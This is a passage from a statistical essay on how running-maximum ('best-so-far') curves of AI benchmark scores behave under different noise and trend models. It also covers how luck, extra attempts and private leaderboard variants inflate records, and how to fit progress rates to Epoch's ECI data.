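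D settles into a stable pattern. Hydrologists use a closely related process for river levels, which drop steadily after a flood until a larger inflow arrives. In *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows* (2024), each value is the larger of a new shock and α times the previous value, and the process is stationary only if α is between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns multiplying by α into subtracting a constant, so α corresponds to e^(−c). Any positive drift gives an α below 1, but in the model with no improvement, the drift is zero, α is 1, and the curve never settles.

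*Method of moments estimators for the extremal index* (2019) gives the long-run solution of the same kind of process. The current value is the largest of all past shocks, after each has shrunk by the factor α for every period since it happened. On the curve, a surprise from 30 attempts ago determines today's value only if it is still the largest after losing 30 times c.

The curve is therefore trend-stationary after a while, staying around a line parallel to the true trend. With Gumbel noise, its typical distance from that line is 1.28, the same as for a single attempt, whether after a hundred attempts or a million.

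Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the chance that attempt n sets a record in this model:

(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−cn)).

With c = 0.1, the chance is 52% at the second attempt, 15% at the tenth and 11% at the twentieth. It then levels off at 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. In the model without improvement, the chance falls towards zero.

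A small error in the record remains after the next attempt if that attempt doesn't set a new record, which happens 90.5% of the time in the long run. Franke and colleagues also point out that with Gumbel noise, one record doesn't make another more or less likely, so the chance that an error lasts through ten attempts is 0.905^10, or 37%. The chance that it lasts through 50 is less than 1%. On average, a small error fades as it would in an ordinary series with a carry-over share of 0.905.

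Even 50 values wouldn't reliably separate 0.905 from 1. In an ordinary series of that length, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06, so the true value would be less than two standard errors below one. (Formal unit-root tests on real curves bring difficulties of their own, and belong with the estimation of rates.)

A drift of 0.1 is plausible. In Epoch's September edition, 18 of the roughly 225 models released since GPT-4 (8%) set a record when they came out, which would correspond to a drift of about 0.08. The comparison is loose because many of those models were small and unlikely to set a record. Leaving them out would raise the record rate and lower the persistence.

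Wergen recounts that Ballerini and Resnick proved in the 1980s that the record rate settles at a constant for any noise with a finite average, not only Gumbel noise. With other kinds of noise, the exact formulas change and the records are no longer independent. In simulations by Franke and colleagues, a record was less likely right after another record than it would be if records were independent. A drift has less effect when the noise has a heavier tail, and it eventually stops mattering if the tail is so heavy that the average is infinite. Percentage scores can't have such a tail because they can't exceed 100%.

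AI attempts aren't independent, because laboratories copy methods and build new models on old ones. If the dependence between attempts fades quickly, Godrèche and colleagues expect the records in a long series to behave much as they would with independent attempts. If each system starts from the previous one's full performance level, the dependence doesn't fade, and the attempts behave more like a random walk.

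### The start-up effect

A trend-stationary curve can still overstate progress near its beginning. The first value is the first attempt, while later values are the best of many, so the curve rises from the level of a typical attempt to its usual height above the trend, in addition to the real improvement.

With Gumbel noise, the size of the effect has an exact formula. The probability that the curve is at or below x after n attempts is the product of the probabilities for the individual attempts. The product is another Gumbel distribution, with its peak at

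ln(e^c + e^(2c) + … + e^(nc)) = c·n + ln[(1 − e^(−cn)) / (1 − e^(−c))].

The first term is the true trend. The second is the height of the curve above it. With c = 0.1, the values are as follows:

| Attempt | True trend | Curve | Height above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.89 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 4.21 | 2.21 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 7.35 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 12.35 | 2.35 |

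The curve climbs by 0.31 per attempt from attempt 1 to attempt 10, and by 0.105 per attempt from attempt 20 to attempt 50. Someone who compared the two stretches would conclude that progress had slowed to a third of its earlier rate, even though the true drift is 0.1 throughout.

The effect ends because old attempts stop being competitive. An attempt from 30 steps ago starts 3 units behind the newest one, so it is unlikely to still hold the record. In the long run the curve is as high as the best of about 10.5 attempts at the current level would be, since ln 10.5 is 2.35. After ten attempts, the equivalent number is only 6.6. Without any drift, old attempts would remain competitive forever, and the height would be ln n, which is 2.3 after ten attempts, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. (If the number of attempts per month grows, the curve also climbs faster than the systems improve, but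 that is a separate effect and can occur at any time.)

The start-up period is shorter when the drift is larger relative to the noise. If c is 1 instead of 0.1, the curve's height above the trend never exceeds 0.46, and it nearly reaches that height after four attempts. A benchmark on which each new system clearly beats the last therefore has hardly any start-up effect. The effect is largest where progress is slow and scores are noisy.

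The running maximum begins with the first attempt on the list used to build the curve, which may be much later than the first attempt anyone made. Dropping all results before 2025, for instance, makes the curve start climbing again from the first remaining result. It is better to compute the running maximum from the full list and then fit the trend to the later part.

That remedy isn't available for a new class of systems. Epoch's curve for reasoning models starts in September 2024 with o1-mini, at 136.64, when its only competitor was o1-preview. Three months later, o1 scored 142.67, a gain of 6 points, whereas a rate of 14 points a year would give 3.7 over the same period. Either a start-up effect or a real advance from o1-mini to o1 would produce an early gain like this, and a single gap between two records isn't enough to distinguish them.

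### Attempts that follow a random walk

In the third model, each system builds on the one before it, so that

X(t) = X(t−1) + c + ξ(t),

where c is the drift and ξ(t) is a new surprise. Each surprise is permanent, as when rival laboratories copy a better training method, and it would be permanent even if nobody plotted a running maximum.

The curve inherits this permanence. It always equals the latest attempt plus the gap between that attempt and the record. If the drift is positive and the surprises have a finite spread, the gap settles into a fixed distribution. Adding such a gap to a unit-root series doesn't remove the unit root, and in the long run the changes in the curve are stationary too. Of the three models, only this one fits the textbook description.

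The two-curve comparison shows that the unit root comes from improvements that carry over to later systems, not from taking the running maximum. If a real, unexpected improvement raises one system's score by 5 points, it also raises every later system's score by 5 points, and the curve ends up permanently 5 points higher. If the 5 points come from a marking error, later systems don't benefit, and the curves with and without the error merge once a later system beats the false score.

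Without drift, when the walk is equally likely to go up or down, the model behaves differently. *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* (Majumdar, Schehr and Wergen, 2012) gives a record rate of about 1/√(πn) after n steps and an expected total of about 2√(n/π) records. These figures are the same for every continuous and symmetric distribution of the surprises. The surprises in the walk are still permanent, but the record rate keeps falling, so the curve lacks the stationary changes that the textbook definition also requires.

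Its plateaus can be very long. Majumdar and colleagues recount an early result that the longest-standing record of such a walk lasts, on average, for about 63% of the walk's history. A curve can therefore stay flat for more than half of its length without any particular cause.

Even a small drift greatly changes the number of records. In simulations, Wergen, Bogner and Krug (2011, *Record statistics for biased random walks, with an application to financial data*) found that when the drift is small, the record rate levels off at about 1.39 times the drift divided by the standard deviation of the surprises. If the drift is a tenth of the standard deviation, the rate levels off at 14%. This takes on the order of 100 steps, because the drift has to build up before it stands out from the surprises. If the drift is twice the standard deviation, over 97% of attempts set records, so the best-so-far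 curve is almost the same as the series itself.

Wergen and colleagues compared this model with the daily prices of 366 shares in the S&P 500 from 1990 to early 2009. Over 5,000 trading days, a random walk without drift would set about 80 records, while the shares averaged 167. Their average drift was about a fortieth of the typical daily movement, but that was enough to double the number of records. The approximate formula gave almost exactly the observed figure, which the researchers attributed to luck because 5,000 days is well outside the range in which the formula should be accurate. Simulations of the model still matched the data reasonably well.

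The expected numbers of records in the three models are close together at first and then diverge:

| Attempts | Fixed distribution | Steady trend (c = 0.1) | Random walk without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 97.9 | 35.7 |

In the long run, the number of records grows like the logarithm of n in the first column, in proportion to n in the second, and like the square root of n in the third. *Generalized Records for Functional Time Series with Application to Unit Root Tests* (Martínez-Hernández and Genton, 2019) uses this difference to build a unit-root test for data in which each observation is a whole curve, such as wind speed over a day.

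Counting records is much less helpful for AI benchmarks. After ten attempts the three models differ by less than one record, and even after 100, the steady trend and the driftless walk differ by only one. The more serious problem is that a random walk with drift, like a steady trend, sets records at a roughly constant rate. Those are the two realistic models, because the best AI scores have clearly been rising. A constant rate can rule out a fixed distribution, but it can't show whether surprises in the systems are permanent.

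The individual attempts are more informative than the running maximum. Régnier, Dolgushev and Bénichou (2023), in *Full Record Statistics of 1d Random Walks*, point out that the current record of a random walk isn't enough to predict the future of its running maximum, because the walk's current position also matters. Suppose the curves for two benchmarks have both been flat at 62. If the latest system scored 61 on one and 50 on the other, a new record is probably close on the first and a long way off on the second. When the latest system sets a record, the current record is enough, because it equals that system's score.

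With independent attempts, by contrast, a low latest score is bad luck and has no effect on the next one. If the trend and the noise are known, the current record and the date are all an analyst needs to predict the curve. Analysts can therefore compare the models by checking whether a system that scores below trend tends to have successors that also score below trend, which the finished graph doesn't show. Real benchmark lists complicate the comparison because successive entries may come from different laboratories or be small, cheap systems.

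### How long a false high score lasts

Only the part of a scoring error that lies above the current record affects the running maximum. Suppose the record is 150 and a model that deserves 146 gets 151. Its score is 5 points too high, but the curve is only 1 point too high. If the model had deserved 150, the same error would have raised the curve by the full 5 points.

If there is a trend, the error lasts until the trend overtakes it, which takes roughly the size of the lift divided by the rate of progress. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a 5-point lift lasts a little over four months. At the rate for models without reasoning training, 6 points a year, it would last ten months.

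The delay is uneven because actual records arrive in jumps. We can add 5 points to each reasoning-model record in Epoch's September table, one at a time, and look up when another model first beat the inflated score. This exercise excludes GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, and ignores the effect that a wrong benchmark result would have on the other models' estimated scores. Later models beat nine of the inflated scores, after a median delay of 129 days, which is close to what the simple division gives. The delays ranged from 77 days for GPT-5.3 Codex to 233 days for o1. By the end of the data, no model had beaten the inflated scores for the three newest records, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

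A falsely high score hides every real record below it until a later model overtakes it, and from then on the curve is the same as it would have been without the mistake. If o1's score had been inflated to 147.67, for example, the curve would have shown no progress from December 2024 to August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro would not have counted as records.

A false score lasts much longer without a trend, because it stands until an attempt from the same fixed distribution happens to beat it. If scores are spread evenly between 40 and 60, only one attempt in 20 beats a false score of 59, so it lasts for 20 attempts on average. With Gumbel noise, scores have no upper limit, but each extra unit makes the wait about 2.7 times as long. A false score 5 units above a typical attempt would last for roughly 150 attempts. With a drift of 0.1, each extra unit adds only about ten attempts.

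For a random walk with drift, the average delay is again roughly the lift divided by the drift, if the curve was at the latest system's level when the error occurred. A walk without drift will eventually pass any false score, but the average delay is infinite because some walks fall a long way before they recover.

No correctly marked attempt can beat a score mistakenly recorded above a benchmark's maximum. If the maximum is 60 and a marking error produces a 61, the curve stays at 61 until someone corrects the list.

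## How more attempts and noisy scores raise the curve

The models in the previous section have one attempt per period. Real curves are plotted by date, and developers release far more systems in some years than in others. A year with 200 attempts gives the running maximum more chances to rise than a year with 20, even if the typical system is no better. Errors in the scores also raise the curve, because the highest score is more likely than the others to have been inflated by luck.

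### The best of n equal systems

As in the model with a fixed distribution, the expected best score of n equally good systems rises with n. How fast it rises depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. For three shapes of distribution, the expected best lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

| Attempts | Evenly spread between two limits | Normal | Gumbel |
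|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 5.39 |

If scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, the best score soon gets close to the top of the range and has little left to gain. Normally distributed scores have no upper limit, but each doubling of attempts raises the best score by less, on average, than the one before. Going from 10 to 20 attempts adds 0.33 standard deviations, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds 0.20. If scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential tail, every doubling adds the same amount on average, 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the distribution's scale.

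Percentage scores near a benchmark's ceiling probably behave most like evenly spread scores. An index with no maximum, such as the ECI, could have a longer tail.

### When the number of attempts grows

Now let the number of attempts per period grow at a rate g, so that period t has N(t) = N₀·e^(gt) of them. Each attempt scores c·t plus Gumbel noise with a scale of 1, as in the steady-trend model. The probability that every attempt in period t is at or below x is

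[exp(−e^(−(x − c·t)))]^N(t) = exp(−e^(−(x − c·t − ln N(t)))).

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, shifted upwards by ln N(t), which equals ln N₀ + g·t. The best score of each period therefore behaves exactly like a single attempt with a drift of c + g. The earlier results for single attempts carry over, and once the start-up effect has passed, the slope of the curve is

c + g.

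If the noise has a scale of s instead of 1, the slope is c + s·g. Suppose s is 2 percentage points, typical quality improves by 3 points a year, and the number of attempts doubles every year. Then g is 0.69, and the curve rises by 4.4 points a year. If the number of attempts stops growing, the slope eventually falls to 3 points a year, which looks like a slowdown in AI even though the systems are improving as fast as before.

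For the ECI, this effect looks small. The model counts in Epoch's September edition imply roughly five releases a month before reasoning models appeared and six a month since, so g is only about 0.1 a year. Even with a noise scale of 5 ECI points, growth in the number of models would add about half a point a year to a slope of 14. This estimate leaves out unpublished attempts.

Economists have used the same arithmetic to explain economic growth. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) describes two such models, by Samuel Kortum (1997) and Charles Jones (2021). Both treat research roughly as repeated draws from a fixed distribution, with the best draw so far determining productivity. In Jones's model, researchers combine recipes. N recipes have 2^N possible combinations, so each new recipe doubles the number of possible attempts. With Gumbel noise,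 each new recipe would add 0.69 to the expected best, and a steady supply of recipes would produce steady growth. In the formula, c is zero and the whole slope comes from g.

Erdil and Sevilla object that this explanation can fit any curve that never falls if we are free to choose both the shape of the tail and the rate of sampling. We therefore can't tell from the curve alone how much of its slope is c and how much is g.

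Whether a rise from extra attempts counts as progress depends on why the scores differ. If some systems are better than others, the best of a hundred is usually better than the best of ten, and someone can use it. If the scores differ only because of measurement error, extra attempts raise the best score without producing a better system.

Most lists of scores reflect both real differences in ability and random error. Suppose the true abilities of ten systems have a standard deviation of 3 points and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If both are normal, the scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the top score is on average 6.3 points above the mean. Error accounts for 47% of the variance, so it also accounts for 47% of that 6.3-point gap on average. This means the top scorer's true ability is on average 3.4 points above the mean, and error adds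 the other 2.9 points.

### Lucky scores

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the score of a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. If ten equally good models took the test and their errors were independent, the best score would on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 4.4 points, too high.

The inflation of 4.4 points is an upper estimate, because all ten models answer the same questions. If the 198 questions happen to be easier than the subject as a whole, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one model beat another. Only luck that differs between models affects which one scores highest. If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 4.4 points to 3.1, a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 2.0, and ten copies of a model that gave identical answers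 would have none.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on 14 real benchmarks. They drew a random sample of tasks from each benchmark, found the model that scored highest on it, and recorded how far that score exceeded the model's score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 samples and scaled it to the size of the full test. They scored every model on the same sampled tasks, so the method accounts for the models sharing questions.

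The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. It was greatest on short tests. The largest estimate was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, and the smallest was for WildBench, which has 988. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

Two of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, tied for the top score of 79.2%. That score was an estimated 0.9 points too high. The method couldn't clearly separate the two leaders from 11 other systems. If all 13 were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high on average. The estimate is much lower partly because the systems were tested on the same tasks and partly because they aren't all equally good.

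To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winner's score fell by 2.4 points on average across the benchmarks. After the correction, the average discrepancy was 0.7 points. (Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of a whole one, so these figures are higher than those for the full tests.)

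During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation that Xu and colleagues estimate for the current leaders. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one system has narrowly beaten another. It is weaker evidence against the slope of the curve, because luck presumably inflated the earlier records too. If every record is 0.9 points too high, the slope is still correct. The slope is wrong if the inflation changes over time, for example because more closely matched systems start to compete.

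Repeated tests of the same model are also attempts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected scores for 3,796 model-benchmark pairs, of which 357 had more than one published score, with an average of 3.3 each. If three scores differ only by chance, the highest is on average 0.85 standard errors above their expected value. Some of the differences between published scores come from harnesses and effort settings, so the highest score isn't always due to chance alone.

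### Attempts that stay private

Xu and colleagues' correction covers only the systems on the list, and a developer may have tested many others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

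"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some developers had tested several private variants of a model at once, with no obligation to publish all the results. It identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. It found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

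A developer who releases the best of N variants submits the highest of N noisy ratings rather than a single rating. Singh and colleagues simulated how much this raises the rating, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

They also tested this on the real site by submitting the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

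LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any developer may test variants if the site has capacity.

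Estimates of the gain from choosing the best of several variants disagree mostly because they imply different spreads in the variants' ratings. If the ratings are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires 27, and LMArena's estimate of 11 points from 50 variants requires about 5. Voting noise alone would produce a standard deviation close to 5 after 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is consistent with variants that are equally good. Larger gains require variants that differ in quality, and then much of the gain reflects a better model. LMArena makes this point too, saying that it helps developers find their best models.

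The experiment with identical models fits both accounts. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, the standard error of each rating is about 11 points, and two identical models will typically differ by 12 points. So a gap of 17 is unremarkable, as LMArena says. But a developer who could publish the better of the two ratings would gain 6 points on average without improving the model.

In an earlier reply, the operators said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, objected that this doesn't address the cherry-picking. A developer can submit dozens of models and release the one with the highest score, and outsiders don't learn how the others scored.

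New votes solve part of the problem for the leaderboard by replacing lucky ratings with more accurate ones. But a best-so-far curve built from old copies of the leaderboard still keeps each model's highest early rating, even after the model's current rating has fallen. Whoever builds the curve should take all the ratings from one recent edition, as with the ECI.

### Whether repeated sampling explains real curves

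Extra attempts can raise a curve by themselves, so AI developers could in principle just be sampling more often from an unchanging distribution. Erdil and Sevilla argue against one version of this idea by pointing out that if attempts arrive at a constant rate, the gaps between records should grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, each time.

In their example, the current record is in the top 10% of the distribution, so it takes ten attempts on average to beat it. The new record will on average be in the top 5%, so the next one takes 20 attempts. Over many records, the gaps grow by a factor of e each time, rather than 2, because the factors compound. Each record multiplies the share of the distribution still above the curve by a random number between 0 and 1. The average of that number is one half, but the average of its logarithm is −1, so in the long run the share shrinks by a factor of e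 per record.

Erdil and Sevilla did not see this pattern in 435 machine-learning benchmarks from Papers with Code, or in the world records for finishing video games fastest. The gaps were either constant or growing slowly. They ran no formal test because they considered the mismatch obvious from the graphs.

The ECI has the same mismatch. Its 13 records for reasoning models have 12 gaps between them. The first gap was about three months and the last was less than seven weeks, but the last should have been about 60,000 times as long as the first.

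Jones's model avoids the problem by letting the number of attempts grow exponentially, which keeps the gaps between records constant. But for the ECI, the total number of attempts would have to grow roughly a thousandfold every year to produce records this often from a fixed distribution. The number of released models has grown far more slowly. Only a vast number of unseen attempts could make up the difference, for example if we counted every experiment inside a laboratory.

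Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, avoid the question of timing by counting attempts instead of months. A fixed distribution produces about ln n records in n attempts, however quickly they arrive. Yin and Wang examined more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine sets of data:

| Field and source | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials, from Reaxys | 33 | 38,576 |
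| Protein structures, from the Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| Artificial intelligence, from Papers with Code | 385 | 10,439 |
| Computational biomedicine, from the DREAM Challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Data science, from Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| Data science, from TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on hard computational problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 lap speeds | 41 | 589,081 |
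| Laboratory experiments in building a wheel | 56 | 1,400 |

They report the same three patterns in every field. First, waiting times for the next record have a heavy tail, with most attempts falling within a few very long plateaus. The probability of a wait of w attempts falls roughly as w to the power of −2 or −3, although Yin and Wang caution that such power laws are hard to establish from data.

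Over n attempts, the number of records grows faster than ln n but slower than n. This is evidence against a fixed distribution of scores, which would produce fewer records, and also against a steady upward trend, which would produce more. The heavy-tailed waits between records are not evidence against a fixed distribution, because it produces them too.

The third pattern is clustering. The longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be, so the number of records varies far more between tasks than it would if records were independent. With independent records and an average of 10, the standard deviation would be at most about 3, but Yin and Wang find it grows roughly in proportion to the average.

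Some of the clustering may come from differences between tasks. If some tasks are easy to improve on and others are nearly finished, recent success will predict further success in the pooled data, even if records within each task are independent. A driftless random walk also produces clustered records, and its √n growth also lies between ln n and n. But its waiting times have an even heavier tail, with a power of −1.5, which is evidence for a different explanation.

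Yin and Wang's explanation is that innovators work in two ways. In their model, a solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. A radical attempt redraws all the components at random. An incremental attempt starts from the best solution so far and redraws one component. Innovators keep trying new versions of that component until one beats the current version, then move on to the next component.

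Records cluster because each success moves the search to a component that is still easy to improve. After n attempts in total and Q attempts since the last record, the probability that the next w attempts all fail to set a record is approximately

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q).

The first factor is for radical attempts and the second for incremental ones. When n is 100, the chance of a new record within the next 5 attempts is 52% if the last record was 5 attempts ago, but only 13% if it was 50 attempts ago.

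The share of radical attempts doesn't appear in this formula. A higher share means more radical attempts in future, but each one also has to beat more past radical attempts, and the two effects cancel. The model predicts that the number of records grows like n/ln n as long as some attempts are incremental.

The model also implies that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution and build on it. Yin and Wang tested this with the programming contests, some of which kept solutions secret for the first two days. Open phases had about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. In closed contests, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The same might apply to AI companies that keep their methods secret, but Yin and Wang predicted this without testing it.

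The evidence for AI itself is thin. About 85% of the solutions come from Kaggle and only 0.15% from the Papers with Code data, which has an average of 27 attempts per task. Researchers are also more likely to publish results that beat the state of the art than results that don't. Leaving out failures would make records look more common than they are and push their number above ln n even if the attempts came from a fixed distribution. Kaggle is less vulnerable to this problem because it logs poor submissions too.

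Together, the results and the gaps between ECI records still make it unlikely that resampling alone explains the AI curves, though sampling can add to their slope. New systems build on old ones, so attempts get better as well as more numerous.

### Alternatives to the maximum

The simplest way to make a curve less sensitive to luck is to plot the mean of the best k scores so far. Using the top three for the ten invented scores in the first section removes the 12-point jump and the plateau. The mean rises from 45 to 49.7 at attempt 6, and then to 51, 53, 55 and 58, which is closer to the steady improvement in the underlying scores.

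However, a top-k mean doesn't remove the effect of extra attempts. With an exponential tail, doubling the number of attempts raises the second-best and third-best scores by about as much as the best, so the slope is still c + g. Removing g requires the number of scores in the mean to grow with the number of attempts, as it does in the mean of the top 5%.

A high quantile has the same advantage. The 98th percentile is the score that 2% of systems exceed. For a fixed distribution, it is the same for 100 systems as for 10,000, apart from sampling error, so its slope is c.

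In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the 98th percentile to estimate what score a model can reach with a given amount of computing power for its initial training. They chose it over the highest observed score because outliers were common. Their fitting method penalises each point a score lies above the estimated boundary 49 times as heavily as each point a score lies below it, so the best fit leaves about 2% of the models above the boundary.

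They then fitted the boundary to older models and measured the share of newer models that scored above it. On four of six benchmarks, that share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. On a difficult mathematics test, the share was noticeably higher, so the score attainable with a given amount of computing power had risen. Having more models wouldn't by itself produce this result, because the comparison uses the share above the boundary.

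Quantiles depend on which systems are included. Suppose developers release 100 strong models one year, and the next year release 100 equally strong models and 100 small, weaker ones. The 98th percentile now marks the cutoff for the top 4% of the strong models instead of the top 2%, so it drops even though the strong models are as good as before. Someone building the curve can reduce this problem by setting a fixed entry rule, such as a minimum amount of training compute.

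They also need a lot of data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) applies the method to about 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For each technical property, such as the clock speed of memory chips, M'Hamdi and Jeong calculated the 99th percentile of the products released each year and took the running maximum of those annual values. For properties where lower is better, they used the 1st percentile. They left out years with fewer than 40 products.

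How well the 99th percentile protects against outliers varies from year to year with the number of products. With only 40 products, it lies between the best and second-best values, so it is almost as sensitive to outliers as the maximum. A single mistake hardly matters when there are 4,000 products, because about 40 of them lie above the 99th percentile. If the curve is a running maximum of the annual values, a falsely high value still stays in it until a later one exceeds it.

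Their curves still rise in steps. In a detailed study of 29 properties, 49 of 63 periods of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average. That share is high partly because they required a large gain in the first year of each window but not in the other two. Few AI benchmarks have 40 comparable systems a year, so for most of them a 99th percentile would differ little from a maximum.

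The record holder's first score is biased upward because it was used to select the winner. A retest on new questions doesn't have this bias. Repeating the same questions removes the luck in the model's answers but doesn't correct for a set of questions that happens to suit the model. The new score has to replace the old one, because keeping the higher of the two would again favor luck. It also makes sense to retest the runners-up, since one of them may be the real leader.

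Anyone who publishes a record can say how many attempts went into it. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the result of every variant, including private ones, and limit how many each developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena planned a milder measure. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes.

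Readers can estimate how much of a record score is due to luck if they know the number of attempts and roughly how noisy the scores are. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. Closely related variants tested on the same questions are likely to have more similar errors, so their best score would be inflated by less.

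## Estimating a rate of progress

People usually fit a trend to a best-so-far curve to estimate the average gain per year, with a margin of error. The estimate depends on which points are used to fit the line, and the margin depends mostly on whether deviations from the trend fade or are permanent. For the ECI, most reasonable ways of fitting the best scores give between 13 and 15 points a year, but the margin of error more than doubles if deviations are permanent.

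### Which points to fit

Epoch AI's September table lists 103 models released from 17 December 2024, when o1 came out, through June 2026. An analyst could fit a line to all of them, to the 12 that set a record, or to the best score so far at the end of each quarter. The last column of the table shows how each slope would change if o1's score had been 5 points too high.

| Sample | Points | Slope (ECI points a year) | Slope with the error in o1 |
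|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 103 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Record holders | 12 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| Curve at quarter-ends | 7 | 13.5 | 10.5 |

The line through all models measures how fast the average release improves. No single score affects it much, so the error in o1's score hardly matters. But the average depends on what companies choose to release. In April 2026 alone, new models ranged from 142.40 (Gemma 4 31B) to 161.71 (GPT-5.5 Pro), a gap equal to more than a year of progress. Many small models released together can therefore hold down both the average and a high quantile, even while the large models improve.

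The 103 models also provide less information than 103 independent results would. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, and errors in their scores may well be related.

Fitting only the record holders excludes small models and measures how fast the frontier moves. But an early high outlier distorts the fit by raising the start of the line and excluding later models that would otherwise have set records. Adding 5 points to o1's score, for example, lowers the slope by 3 points a year.

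Fitting a trend only to record holders also gives extra weight to periods when records were set often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 set records 16 days apart and contribute one point each, while o1 held the record for 104 days and contributes only one.

Reading the curve at regular dates corrects this and suits anyone who wants to know how quickly the best available system improved over calendar time. But it is just as vulnerable to an early outlier, and it can make the sample look larger than it is. Using month-end instead of quarter-end values gives 19 data points, seven of which repeat the previous month's score, and lowers the least-squares standard error from 0.8 to 0.6 points a year. Daily values would lower it to roughly 0.12, even though all three series come from the same 12 records.

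An analyst can bootstrap the inputs to see how much an outlier matters. The analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of the original data, rebuilds the list of records, and refits the line. A model with a lucky score sets a record in only some draws, so the spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on it. Epoch AI refits its trend in 500 bootstrap samples and uses the middle 90% of the slopes as its interval. Bootstrapping can't correct an error that affects every draw, such as answers that leaked into a model's training data.

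### Two ways to calculate the slope

At the end of each quarter, the best ECI scores were as follows:

| End of | Record holder | Best score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 2.88 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 5.07 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 3.48 |
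| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 3.93 |

Least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. If M(i) is the score at time t(i), and t̄ and M̄ are the averages, the slope is

b = Σ (t(i) − t̄)(M(i) − M̄) / Σ (t(i) − t̄)².

Numbering the quarters from −3 to 3 makes t̄ zero. The numerator is then 94.83 and the denominator is 28, so the slope is 3.39 points a quarter, or 13.5 a year.

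The alternative is to average the changes. All the middle scores cancel, which leaves

d = (M(n) − M(1)) / (n − 1).

The curve rose by 19.81 points over six quarters, or 3.30 points a quarter and 13.2 a year. This rate depends only on the scores of o1 and Claude Fable 5, not on the other five scores.

Like the other method, the least-squares slope is an average of the six changes, but it weights them in the proportions 3, 5, 6, 6, 5 and 3, so each of the two middle changes counts twice as much as the first or the last. It is slightly higher here because the largest change, 5.07, is near the middle.

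### Two margins of error

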